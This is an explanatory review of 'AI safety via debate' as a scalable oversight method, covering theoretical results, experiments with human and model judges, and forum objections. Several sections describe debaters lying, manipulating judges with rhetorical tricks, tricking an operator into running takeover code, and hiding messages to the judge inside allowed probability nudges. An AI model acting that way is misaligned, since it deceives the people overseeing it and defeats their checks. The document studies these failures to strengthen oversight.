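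Wei Dai thought Alice might defend herself by showing that she had reasoned as well as anyone could in the time. The judge would then need to know what good reasoning looks like for a thinker with limited time, and Wei Dai noted that amplification runs into a similar problem. Christiano was "relatively optimistic" that some mechanism could fix the cherry-picking. He suggested training a model to predict the outcome of a debate about each subquestion. With those predictions, a judge could consider all 20 points, not only the one Bob chose. The idea is sensible, but Christiano didn't say how accurate the predictions would have to be, and their errors could add up in the same way as Alice's.

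Wei Dai's assumption that the debater is well calibrated was generous. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that language models put their chance of winning at 73% on average at the start of a debate, although one side has to lose. In a smaller test with five of the ten models, the average started at 50% and rose to 59% by the closing statements. These figures measure confidence in winning whole debates, but a model that overrates its case probably overrates some of its points too.

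### Combining evidence, and questions that involve chance

Irving and colleagues had related doubts, because a debate follows one line of argument while many judgments depend on weighing several. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but Irving and colleagues didn't know whether it works in general. Combining the evidence correctly might sometimes require the judge to understand how to reason with probabilities, and a debater might be unable to convince the judge that the method was sound. Even debating the average of a large dataset takes many steps, because the debaters have to keep splitting the data into smaller groups until the judge can understand them.

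The halving method can check a long simulation if each step has one correct result, but this is harder when steps involve chance, because a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes. In a simulation of the weather, she could pick gusts of wind that are each ordinary but together produce a storm that would almost never happen, and Bob couldn't point to a false step. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. Bob may be able to find some total that drifts in a way that random changes wouldn't, but they didn't believe there would always be one. He could also present a different plausible run with the opposite outcome, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to a fair simulation.

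Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, solved it for a certain class of questions. Their method takes the luck out of the debaters' hands:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out "yes".
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so one honest debater is enough to make the result random.
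3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the step comes out "yes".
4. Bob can stop at any step and dispute the probability. Human raters then judge that step many times, and Alice loses if the share who say "yes" is too far from her figure.

Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there's a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the raters look at that study, and nobody has to read the rest of the review.

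The proof requires the final answer to be stable. If the chance of a "yes" on every human judgment shifts by at most some small amount, the chance of the final answer being "yes" must shift by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgments then grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation. This deals with the dishonest Alice who adds 10 points to everything, because the judge forgives only errors too small to change the outcome.

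But that allowance is very small. In the published version of the method, with K equal to 1, Alice loses if her figure is off by about a sixth of a percentage point, and checking it takes millions of judgments. Proofs like this one are about how the work grows, so a practical version could probably need far fewer. The more serious difficulty is that an honest Alice has to predict people's judgments almost perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do. The theorem therefore assumes the accuracy that Wei Dai argued a debater with limited time can't achieve.

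### Computations the opponent hasn't run

Wei Dai also asked whether two companies competing for a contract could use this kind of debate. Another commenter answered that each company would know things about its own product that the other couldn't check. The commenter thought AI debaters could have the same problem, even though they start from the same information. Alice could run a long computation before the debate and lie about the result, and Bob would have no time to repeat it.

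Christiano considered how AI debaters differ from companies. The same model plays both sides, which might even out the debaters' abilities, but he didn't think this was a large advantage, because in practice a model will be better at arguing some sides of a question than others. It may also be possible to let one debater see the other's internal activity. Irving and colleagues had suggested this in the paper, saying it would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". But Bob might know that Alice was lying about her computation and still have no evidence to show the judge.

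Under the 2023 method, Alice has to write out every step, so Bob can show that her argument fails by naming one wrong step. Bob needs about as much computing time as an honest Alice would have used, so developers would have to give both debaters the same large computing budget. Even then, some flaws may take far more computing time to find than to create, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

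### How much does the judge have to check?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (*Debate is efficient with your time*, 2026) have since worked out how many bits of a debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They show that, for the problems debate can solve efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, they put it at around 20.

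Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have done to check the debate. Bob names one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob named, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs. If the calculation has m steps, the judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits, which is 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The judge can't do much better. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach only about half a million positions, so if a million bits all matter, the judge could never read some of them.

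So the judge's reading doesn't have to grow in proportion to the length of the novel or the program, which was the most worrying part of Wei Dai's first objection. The debaters still have to write everything the judge skips, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows the exact calculation the judge would have done. Nobody can write down such a calculation for a person deciding whether a program is well designed, so the bias towards easily defended answers could remain. A human judgment also involves much more than a bit, and in the caffeine example, one judgment could mean reading a whole study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few checks as the theory predicts.

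*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* drops the assumption that Bob knows where the lie is. Suppose Alice says a claim is true because most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If she's wrong about there being a majority, at least one sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed. Bob picks at random from the two thirds, and has a chance of at least

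(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

of picking one of those. Ten picks would catch her about 94% of the time, even if there were thousands of papers.

If instead Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. An argument where every step must hold is even more sensitive to them.

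When the disputed paper is too hard to judge, Alice breaks that claim down too, and the chance of catching her shrinks at each level. With three levels like the first example, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs, each ending in one judgment, are enough to catch her 95% of the time. Checking everything would take almost a million judgments if each claim had 99 parts. The authors also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can only ask people for verdicts and can't use knowledge of how they reach them.

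They defend the ban on sensitive arguments by arguing that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments and would change if any one of them changed. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) makes a similar case, and adds that developers could make more tasks stable by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This is close to what Irving told Wei Dai in 2018, since the rules favour answers that a judge can be confident of. But Alice loses despite telling the truth if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim.

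The cherry-picking problem also returns. The guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if she is right about every part the debate could reach. Suppose she correctly says that most of 99 papers support the claim, but has misread three of the 66 she counts in favour. If Bob made ten random picks from those 66, he would hit a misread paper in about 37% of debates. He would do better by looking for her mistakes, as Wei Dai expected him to.

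### Do more rounds help?

Experiments with language models mostly find that most of the benefit comes from the first exchange. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, in the pairings where a critic helped, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the whole debate in 94–99% of cases. This comparison covered only verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful for training. Kenton and colleagues trained their models and, in early runs, found no benefit from letting Alice reply to Bob when the judge was at full strength. With a weakened judge, her reply raised accuracy nearly to the level the full-strength judge had reached without it.

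*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) varied the number of rounds more widely. Models debated whether a chatbot's answer was unsafe, and the researchers measured how closely the verdicts matched the correct labels, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

| Rounds of debate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

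The first round accounted for about three quarters of the improvement, and rounds after the third made the verdicts slightly worse. In *MADRAG* (2026), where models argued over the marks for student essays, adding just a second round sharply reduced agreement. The paper suggests that longer debates may wander and contradict themselves. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) found that the best number of rounds for spotting fake news was four for texts of up to 100 words and five for texts of 100 to 300 words. That fits Wei Dai's expectation that longer material needs longer debates, though these texts are all far shorter than a novel.

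People may need more rounds than models do. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes two earlier experiments in which human judges answered questions about short stories. Short debates didn't help the judges in the first experiment, but debates that continued until the judge chose to stop did help in the second. The second group of judges could also question the debaters, and they couldn't read the story, whereas the first group could look at it briefly. Any of these differences could explain why debate helped only in the second experiment.

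The answer to each of these tasks is either short enough to fit on a line, such as a label, a mark or a choice between options, or a program that passes or fails its tests. A test of Wei Dai's software example would need debaters to defend a well-designed program against a faster, badly designed one, after experienced programmers had decided which was better. Researchers could then see whether the worse program wins short debates, and how long a debate has to be before it stops winning.

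## Can debaters manipulate the human judge?

A longer debate won't help a judge who has already made up their mind, or one whom a debater knows how to fool. The first problem is bias: the judge already believes a false claim, so bad arguments for it sound good. Researchers can measure bias and look for ways to reduce it. The second problem is manipulation, where a debater finds a weakness the judge may not know about and uses it to win regardless of the truth.

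### Judges who already believe the false answer

The first of the ten worries in the 2018 paper concerns bias. Alice might open with a false statement that the judge already believes. A debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's reply may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues connected this to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs rather than its logic. For example, many people accept "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, but the same reasoning is obviously bad when "flowers" is replaced with "dogs".

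Irving and colleagues suggested five remedies:

- Several judges could vote.
- Developers could identify the better judges and give their verdicts more weight. Earlier psychological research had partly predicted people's belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
- Better instructions might help, since people score higher on science tests when the wording asks what they know and not what they believe.
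- Developers could work out which questions people judge badly and not rely on debate for those.
- Judges might improve with teaching or practice.

They also expected skilled debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias. That would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and otherwise it would hurt.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned these suggestions into a research programme. They thought debate might amplify the judge's own tendencies, good or bad. A biased judge willing to adjust once someone points out the bias could reach unbiased answers, while a judge who welcomes any evidence for what they already think would reward debaters for supplying more of it. If debate does amplify these tendencies, it would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell didn't know which side of the threshold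 people are on. They also warned that the idea of a threshold was only an intuition, and that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it.

Most of their open questions follow the five remedies, but they add others, such as whether calm, factual debates are easier to judge than emotional ones. The most important addition is whether someone who judges well in one field also judges well in another. Developers want to use debate on questions that nobody can check, so they can only assess a judge by their record on other questions. Irving and Askell were somewhat encouraged by forecasting research, in which a few amateurs, the "superforecasters", predicted world events better than many professionals for years. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

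Because no AI system could yet hold a proper debate, "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed experiments with people in all three roles. Two experts, one of whom would lie, would debate a question in their field before a layperson. The experimenters would need to know the answer, the false answer would have to be plausible, and the judge would need some facts to check. The liar's hesitation or tone of voice also mustn't give them away, because an AI system's wouldn't. To study bias, the paper discussed adapting a well-known study in which researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to employers and found that applicants with white-sounding names got more responses than those with African American-sounding names. Adding a few steps of debate might show whether an argument against a candidate looks obviously racist once somebody has to state it.

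Irving and Askell had informally tried a few expert debates. In one, about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present throughout sided with the liar. This judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions.

### Testing judges with strong beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports the main test of debate with people who hold strong views. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the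 time. The table shows how often judges were right before and after 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with an adviser. About half of that gap came from debate improving their accuracy and half from the adviser reducing it. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 39.5% kept it. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over the adviser was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

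However, comparing the two groups is a weak test of belief bias, because they started out almost equally accurate. Someone's general view of COVID-19 is a poor predictor of whether they will be right about a particular claim. For instance, a person who trusts masks may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. So Bob can sometimes talk a judge out of a false belief, but he usually fails when the judge is sure of it. The single adviser corrected 41.9% of the highly confident judges, though this difference could also be chance.

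Some of the good results with human judges may not last. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods succeed. It concluded that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Carro and colleagues, whose participants read debates about little-known technologies, also tested some of the 2018 remedies. When small groups voted after reading a debate, their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But individuals from much the same pool of participants were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate, not the voting. Discussing the question afterwards made no difference.

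This is roughly the result expected from majority voting. If three people judge independently and each is right 57.6% of the time, the majority is right 61.3% of the time. If each is right only 41.3% of the time, as Carro and colleagues' participants were before reading a debate, the majority is right 37.1% of the time, so voting can't correct a false belief that the judges share.

Relying only on confident judges improved accuracy more. Of the judges who rated their confidence at 75 or higher out of 100 after the debate, 74% were right. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy to 75% but left only 27.6% of the judgments. Developers could use such a cut-off to decide which verdicts to train on, but this would fail if debaters learned to make judges confident in false answers.

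Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold false beliefs. Debate reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, but raised it from 3.5% to 20.2% when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges had instructions both to answer from an assigned viewpoint and to revise it for good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled the conflict.

### An opponent who raises the alarm

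Irving and colleagues also accepted that a sufficiently capable AI system might talk a person into doing something dangerous using only text. Their defence was that debaters make only short statements, so Alice would probably need several to manipulate the judge, and Bob can win by pointing out what she is doing before she finishes.

They hoped that developers would notice the first successful attempts, for example because a debater suddenly won every game in which it moved first. But they admitted that this wouldn't help if the first success let a dangerous system escape human control. They were also uneasy about what kept debate safe. Debate is safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and also if it can correct a debater who suddenly turns dishonest. If only the debaters' honesty protects the judge, one large lapse could remove that protection.

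Wei Dai pointed out that the defence works only if Bob knows about the same weakness in people as Alice, recognises that she is exploiting it, and finds a way to convince the judge before it takes effect. Wei Dai asked how anyone could know that Bob can do all of this for every weakness people have.

The first requirement may be the easiest, since Bob is a copy of Alice and probably knows most of what she knows. Timing is harder, because a warning comes too late if reading Alice's statement is enough to manipulate the judge. Bob also has to convince a judge whose reasoning Alice is already distorting. Always trusting such warnings isn't safe either, because a dishonest Bob could then win by accusing an honest Alice of manipulation.

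Wei Dai also doubted that developers would notice the first attempts at manipulation. A manipulative debater might also win when moving second, or it might win only on questions where it could disguise the attack as an ordinary argument. For instance, if the judge is vulnerable to conspiracy theories, the debater might exploit this only in debates about history or current events.

Christiano, one of the proposal's three authors, replied that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack". When Wei Dai asked whether the paper was more optimistic than Christiano himself, Christiano said its wording was a compromise, though not far from his own view. He thought short statements would help but wouldn't fix the problem.

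### Rhetorical tricks on human judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested a mild form of manipulation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's later speeches to use one of four tricks: anchoring (influencing judges through what they read first), logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose who they thought was guilty.

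The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. The team had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so typical bad rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect.

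The experiment leaves out half of the 2018 defence. When Liu and colleagues added a trick to one side's speeches, they kept the other side's unchanged, so Bob could not tell the judge that Alice was hiding a weak case behind jargon. Some evidence suggests that a warning would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered the question about tricks after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to notice tricks on a side they have already rejected.

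Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, that side always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it went second may have been harder.

These debaters used tricks that people already know about, because the researchers had told them to. Nobody has tested human judges against a much more capable system that looks for their weaknesses by itself, which is the case Wei Dai and Christiano were discussing. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with model judges. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model trained without an opponent learned to impersonate the judge without being taught to. Having an opponent kept this from becoming the dominant strategy.

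*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* extends the 2018 experiment in which players reveal parts of an image to a judge. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell as a single adviser became more capable but held steady with two debaters. However, debate did only slightly better than combining the same judge's verdicts on many random parts of the image, so the opponent seems to have limited the loss of accuracy without adding much insight. When the judges were trained as well, debate was about as effective as a single adviser.

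### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

If Bob can't rely on the judge to believe him, the rules could let him correct the judge's mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a way to do this. It assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose up to a share ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

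A list of every question on which Bob wants to overrule the judge would be far too long to write down. The post therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, the debaters ask Cliff whether to overrule the answer, and then reset him. Developers can test Cliff on a sample of other questions to make sure he doesn't overrule too many. But this requires Cliff to have worked out a great deal before the debate begins.

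A commenter on the post pointed out that the rule can also give Bob too much power. Suppose ε is 1% and there are a million possible questions, so Bob may overrule the judge on 10,000 of them. If the debate is about one medicine and only 200 of those questions concern it, he can overrule every relevant answer, and Alice loses even if she is right. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply was to raise ε until it starts to get in the way of useful work, then lower it a little. But that bases the limit on what is practical, and people may make more errors than it allows.

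The assumption about people's errors has a further problem. Even if people are wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, skilled debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions on which people are nearly always wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly warns that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation will leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In discussing what to test next, Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, which argues that debate has to hold up against the worst claims a debater could find. Most experiments measure average accuracy, which can't show whether it does.

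### Winning by taking over

*The "AI Debate" Debate*, a post from July 2020, raises the concern that a debater could trick the person running the debate into executing code that takes over the world, replaces that person and declares the debater the winner. The danger depends on how far ahead the system plans. A chatbot whose goal concerns only the user's next message would probably never try this, but one that plans over many exchanges might. The post suggests starting with very short debates and lengthening them only until they start to be useful.

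The author doubted that an opponent would do much to protect the judge, because both debaters have the same incentive to manipulate. The post's discussion compares them to two equally good basketball players shooting at one hoop, each trying to score first. Their shots may collide for a while, but one will probably go in eventually.

The proposed solution was to seal the judge in a room and end the debate as soon as the judge leaves. The judge can't run any code until the debate is over, so a debater gains nothing by persuading them to. The proposal left other problems, such as judges who can't follow the arguments, to trial and error, on the grounds that they wouldn't be catastrophic.

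The room would remove one motive for manipulation, but a debater could still mislead the judge about the question itself, and people might act on the answer afterwards. The room would also have to contain everything the judge needs to check. That matters because, in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, much of the honest side's advantage came from quotations the judge could trust.

A commenter whom others called Paul, presumably Christiano, objected that a safe but weak form of debate wouldn't achieve much, because debate is meant to produce honest answers good enough to protect people from malicious AI systems, including any that emerge during training. He added that if an AI system in a carefully controlled laboratory could easily kill its operators, someone else's system would probably have done so already. The author replied that the leading projects might be months ahead of everyone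 else, leaving a period when only their systems were dangerous. Neither convinced the other, though the author became less confident.

Another commenter argued that short planning isn't always safe. Suppose the programmers might leave for a month before typing their next reply. A system that cares only about that reply would then have a month to influence it. If it puts the chance of this at one in 1,000, it will try to maximise

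0.999 × U + 0.001 × V

where U is its reward if they reply as usual and V its reward if they go away. The best message might do almost as well as an ordinary one in the first case while preparing something dangerous for the second. The author answered that a system limited to printing one word before each reply couldn't do this. The commenter agreed that such a system was probably safe but called it "totally useless", and the author accepted that too. What remained unknown was whether debates become useful before they become dangerous.

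Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are usually many ways to win, so a debater with aims beyond winning can choose one that also influences what the judge believes about something else. They analyse this in the 2023 method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which Alice states a probability at each step and loses only if Bob catches an error larger than a small allowance. By adjusting her probabilities within that allowance, she can pass the judge information about an unrelated question and still win.

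The amount of information Alice can pass on grows with the square of the nudge and in proportion to the number of rounds. Halving the allowed nudge therefore cuts the information to a quarter, but making the debate four times as long restores it. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small errors that persist over many rounds. This check limits the strategy but gives the judge more work, and Alice can still pass on information in other ways.

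## Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model of when debate fails

A judge who has no biases and can't be manipulated can still reach the wrong verdict if the debate ends before the important facts have come up. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey, both then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out mathematically when this happens. They expected debate to find the truth on some questions but not others, and wanted to know which. Apart from the 2018 paper, they had hardly any theory of debate to build on.

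### The debate game

Their model begins with a world, meaning one of the many ways things could be. Both debaters know which world they are in, but the judge knows only how likely each world is. The debaters answer a question at the same time, so neither can react to the other's answer. They then take turns arguing until the debate reaches its stopping point. The judge does one experiment, such as comparing the menus of two restaurants, and scores the debaters. The higher-scoring debater's answer wins, and the debate error is the distance between that answer and the truth.

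The world is w, the question is q, and the two answers are a₁ and a₂. The probability distribution π represents the judge's knowledge of how likely each world is. The function τ(q, a, w) measures how far an answer a is from the truth. For many questions it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but for a question about where to eat it could measure how disappointed the diner would be at restaurant a. If o is the winning answer, the debate error is τ(q, o, w).

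Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if this error is zero in every possible world, whichever equilibrium the debaters play. This standard is demanding because a debate fails it if a wrong answer wins in even one very unlikely world. They also define a version that tolerates errors up to some size ε, and a more lenient one that averages the error over all worlds.

Once both debaters have chosen their answers, the rest of the debate resembles chess in that each side sees every move and perfect play leads to a definite score. Debaters who argue perfectly can therefore predict the score for any pair of answers and choose their own answers accordingly.

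### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey needed a simpler game to prove anything specific, so they defined one called feature debate. In it, a world w is an endless list of facts, or features, each a number from 0 to 1. A yes/no fact is 1 if true and 0 if false. The question is about some quantity f(w) that depends on these facts, such as how likely a statement is to be true, and the debaters answer with a number from 0 to 1. Each argument reveals one fact. The idea comes from the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, where the facts were pixels.

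Neither debater lies about a fact in this game, because the judge can check one fact. If Bob lied, Alice would point it out, the judge would check, and Bob would lose. Bob can mislead the judge only by choosing what to reveal.

In a debate of N rounds, each debater reveals N facts. The judge takes in all 2N of them and has no patience for more. The judge starts with the correct probability for every world and updates correctly on each fact, but with one blind spot. The judge treats the facts as if they had turned up by chance, when in reality two debaters with opposite aims selected them. The judge's final belief, written f̂, is the average value of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed facts, with likelier worlds counting for more. If Alice answers a_A and Bob answers a_B, Alice's payoff is

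|f̂ − a_B| − |f̂ − a_A|

and Bob's is the same number with the sign reversed. Alice wins if her answer is closer than Bob's to what the judge ends up believing. The true answer doesn't appear in the formula, and it affects the score only through the facts that the debaters can reveal.

### How many rounds are enough?

If the answer depends on at most N facts, N rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone. The judge then knows the exact answer whatever the opponent does, so neither debater can gain by giving any other answer.

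If the answer depends on even one more fact than that, the guarantee no longer holds. The error can be 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and for a different question it averages 1/2 over all worlds.

Suppose there are five relevant yes/no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and all five happen to be true. The question is whether all five are true, so the right answer is 1. Alice answers 1, Bob answers 0, and they have three rounds. Alice reveals three of the five facts. Bob reveals three facts that have nothing to do with the question. Two relevant facts are still unknown, so the judge puts the chance that everything is true at 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Alice scores

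|1/4 − 0| − |1/4 − 1| = −0.5

and Bob's completely wrong answer wins, although he never said anything false and never said anything relevant.

With four rounds, the judge would end at 1/2 and the debaters would tie. To get the maximal error with only one fact missing, Kovařík and Carey use facts that can take any value between 0 and 1, and ask whether they all equal exactly 1. An exact 1 is so unlikely that the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0 until the last relevant fact appears.

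Bob's answer isn't the best one either, since Alice would have scored +0.25 against his 0 by saying 1/4. At equilibrium both debaters say 1/4, because that is what the judge will believe after three rounds. Both know that all five facts are true, but the scoring rewards them for answering "25% likely". A system trained this way would learn to predict the judge's opinion at the end of the debate, which is useful only if that opinion is close to the truth.

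### Questions that debate handles badly

Kovařík and Carey call the five-fact question unfair because one answer takes much more evidence to defend than the other. Alice needs five facts to prove that everything is true, and Bob only has to avoid helping her. If one of the facts had been false, the honest debater could have shown it in one move. This is a mathematical version of Wei Dai's complaint that short debates favour answers with short justifications.

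Other questions make the debate unstable, leaving its result uncertain until the end. In the paper's example, the question is whether the number of true facts is odd, a function computer scientists call XOR. If each of the five facts is equally likely to be true or false, knowing four of them doesn't help predict the answer, because the fifth can still change it. The judge's estimate therefore stays at 1/2 until all five are revealed. Unless one debater has enough rounds to reveal all five alone, the best answer is 1/2, even though the true answer is always 0 or 1.

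The judge can also be very confident and keep changing sides. Suppose each of the five facts had only a 1% chance of being true, but all five are. As the debaters reveal them one by one, the judge's belief that the number is odd changes as follows.

| True facts revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the total is odd | 5% | 96% | 3% | 98% | 1% | 100% |

After each fact, the judge assumes no more surprises will come. With a longer list of such facts, the last speaker can win by revealing another one if the judge disagrees with them, or something irrelevant if the judge already agrees.

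Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this kind of failure by running the debate in both orders. If the final belief depends a lot on who speaks last, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. In their model, the largest error among the equilibrium answers is at least half the difference between the beliefs that the two orders produce. The test takes little effort and is worth doing, but passing it is only weak evidence that the answer is right. In the five-fact example, the judge ends at 1/4 whoever goes first, which is still wrong by 0.75. Real judges may also favor the first speaker, because early statements influence how they hear later ones.

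The remaining kind of hard question involves distracting evidence. Bob can reveal something true that seems to refute Alice's case but has an innocent explanation, which Alice then has to spend time giving. For example, Bob might point out that a third of the patients in a medical trial dropped out. If they dropped out because they had moved house, the trial may be fine, but Alice needs a turn to say so.

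The paper builds this from a function S(x, y), where x = 1 is an unlikely problem and y = 1 is an equally unlikely fix. S is 0 if the problem exists without the fix, and 1 otherwise. Multiplying f by S changes nothing at first, because the judge has no reason to expect the problem. When Bob reveals x = 1, the judge's belief drops to 0, and Alice must reveal y = 1 to restore it. Each such exchange uses one turn from each debater. But the fix can also have k parts, all of which Alice must reveal, so she needs k turns to answer a single move by Bob. She loses if she has fewer than k turns left.

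### When a short debate gets close

Kovařík and Carey also found two cases in which a debate can come close to the truth without covering all the facts. In one, each fact is independent evidence for or against a conclusion, as when someone lists the pros and cons of buying a car. Each fact then multiplies the odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the other facts. Each debater's best strategy is to reveal the strongest evidence for their own side, and it makes no difference who goes first.

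Suppose the question is whether a used car will last five years, and the judge starts at even odds. Five facts favour "yes" and multiply the odds by 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2. Two favour "no" and divide the odds by 16 and 2. Together, the seven facts give odds of 8 to 1 for "yes", or 89%. But after two rounds, Alice has multiplied the odds by 32 and Bob has divided them by 32, so the judge is back at 50%. Three more rounds would bring the judge to the correct 89%, because Alice has three facts left and Bob has none.

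The error depends on how much evidence each side has left over. A short debate favours a case made of a few large points over one made of many small ones. The judge can limit the error, though, because debaters who lead with their best evidence have nothing stronger left. After two rounds in the car example, each of Alice's remaining facts can multiply the odds by at most 4, and each of Bob's can at most halve them. If the judge knows that only seven facts matter, the final odds must be between 8 to 1 against and 64 to 1 in favour. This wide range would narrow with more rounds. The judge can use the same reasoning to stop the debate early once the losing side can no longer catch up.

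In the other favourable case, each argument carries very little information, but some facts matter much more than others and everyone knows which. A debater might reveal that someone lives in a certain city without giving the address. The model writes each feature as a binary number, so that 0.75 is 0.11, and each argument reveals the next digit of one feature. Kovařík and Carey assume that the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, the third by at most L/8, and so on. Under these assumptions the error after N rounds is at most

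L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L equal to 1, that is about 0.03 after 25 rounds and 0.001 after 100.

The bound holds because either debater can enforce it alone. Alice can do so by revealing a digit of the first feature, then another digit of the first and one of the second, then one digit of each of the first three, and so on. After 1 + 2 + … + n turns, the answers in the worlds that still fit the evidence differ by at most L(n + 2)/2^(n+1), so Bob can do little to mislead the judge.

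These results depend on knowing a lot about the question in advance. Unrelated people's answers to a questionnaire are close to independent evidence, and a survey's organisers can work out how much another hundred replies could change the result. But in a dispute about immigration policy, one of the paper's examples of a debate that might go wrong, nobody can say beforehand which facts matter most or whether the next fact will reverse the meaning of the last.

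### Shah's reply: let the debaters challenge each other

Rohin Shah, who had written about the 2018 proposal in his newsletter, liked the analysis of the favourable cases but was unconvinced by the unfavourable ones for two reasons.

One of Shah's objections was to the standard of success. Kovařík and Carey ask whether the winning answer is correct, whereas Shah thought it was enough for the answer to be more accurate, on average, than the one the judge would have reached alone. The five-fact debate does well by Shah's standard. The five facts can be true or false in 32 equally likely combinations, and in 31 of them at least one fact is false. In those cases the honest debater reveals a false fact, and the judge gets the exact answer. In the remaining combination the judge's answer is off by 0.75, so the average error is about 0.02. A judge who heard no debate would believe "all true" with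 probability 1/32 and would be off by about 0.06 on average. Even when all five facts are true, the debate raises the judge's belief from 3% to 25%.

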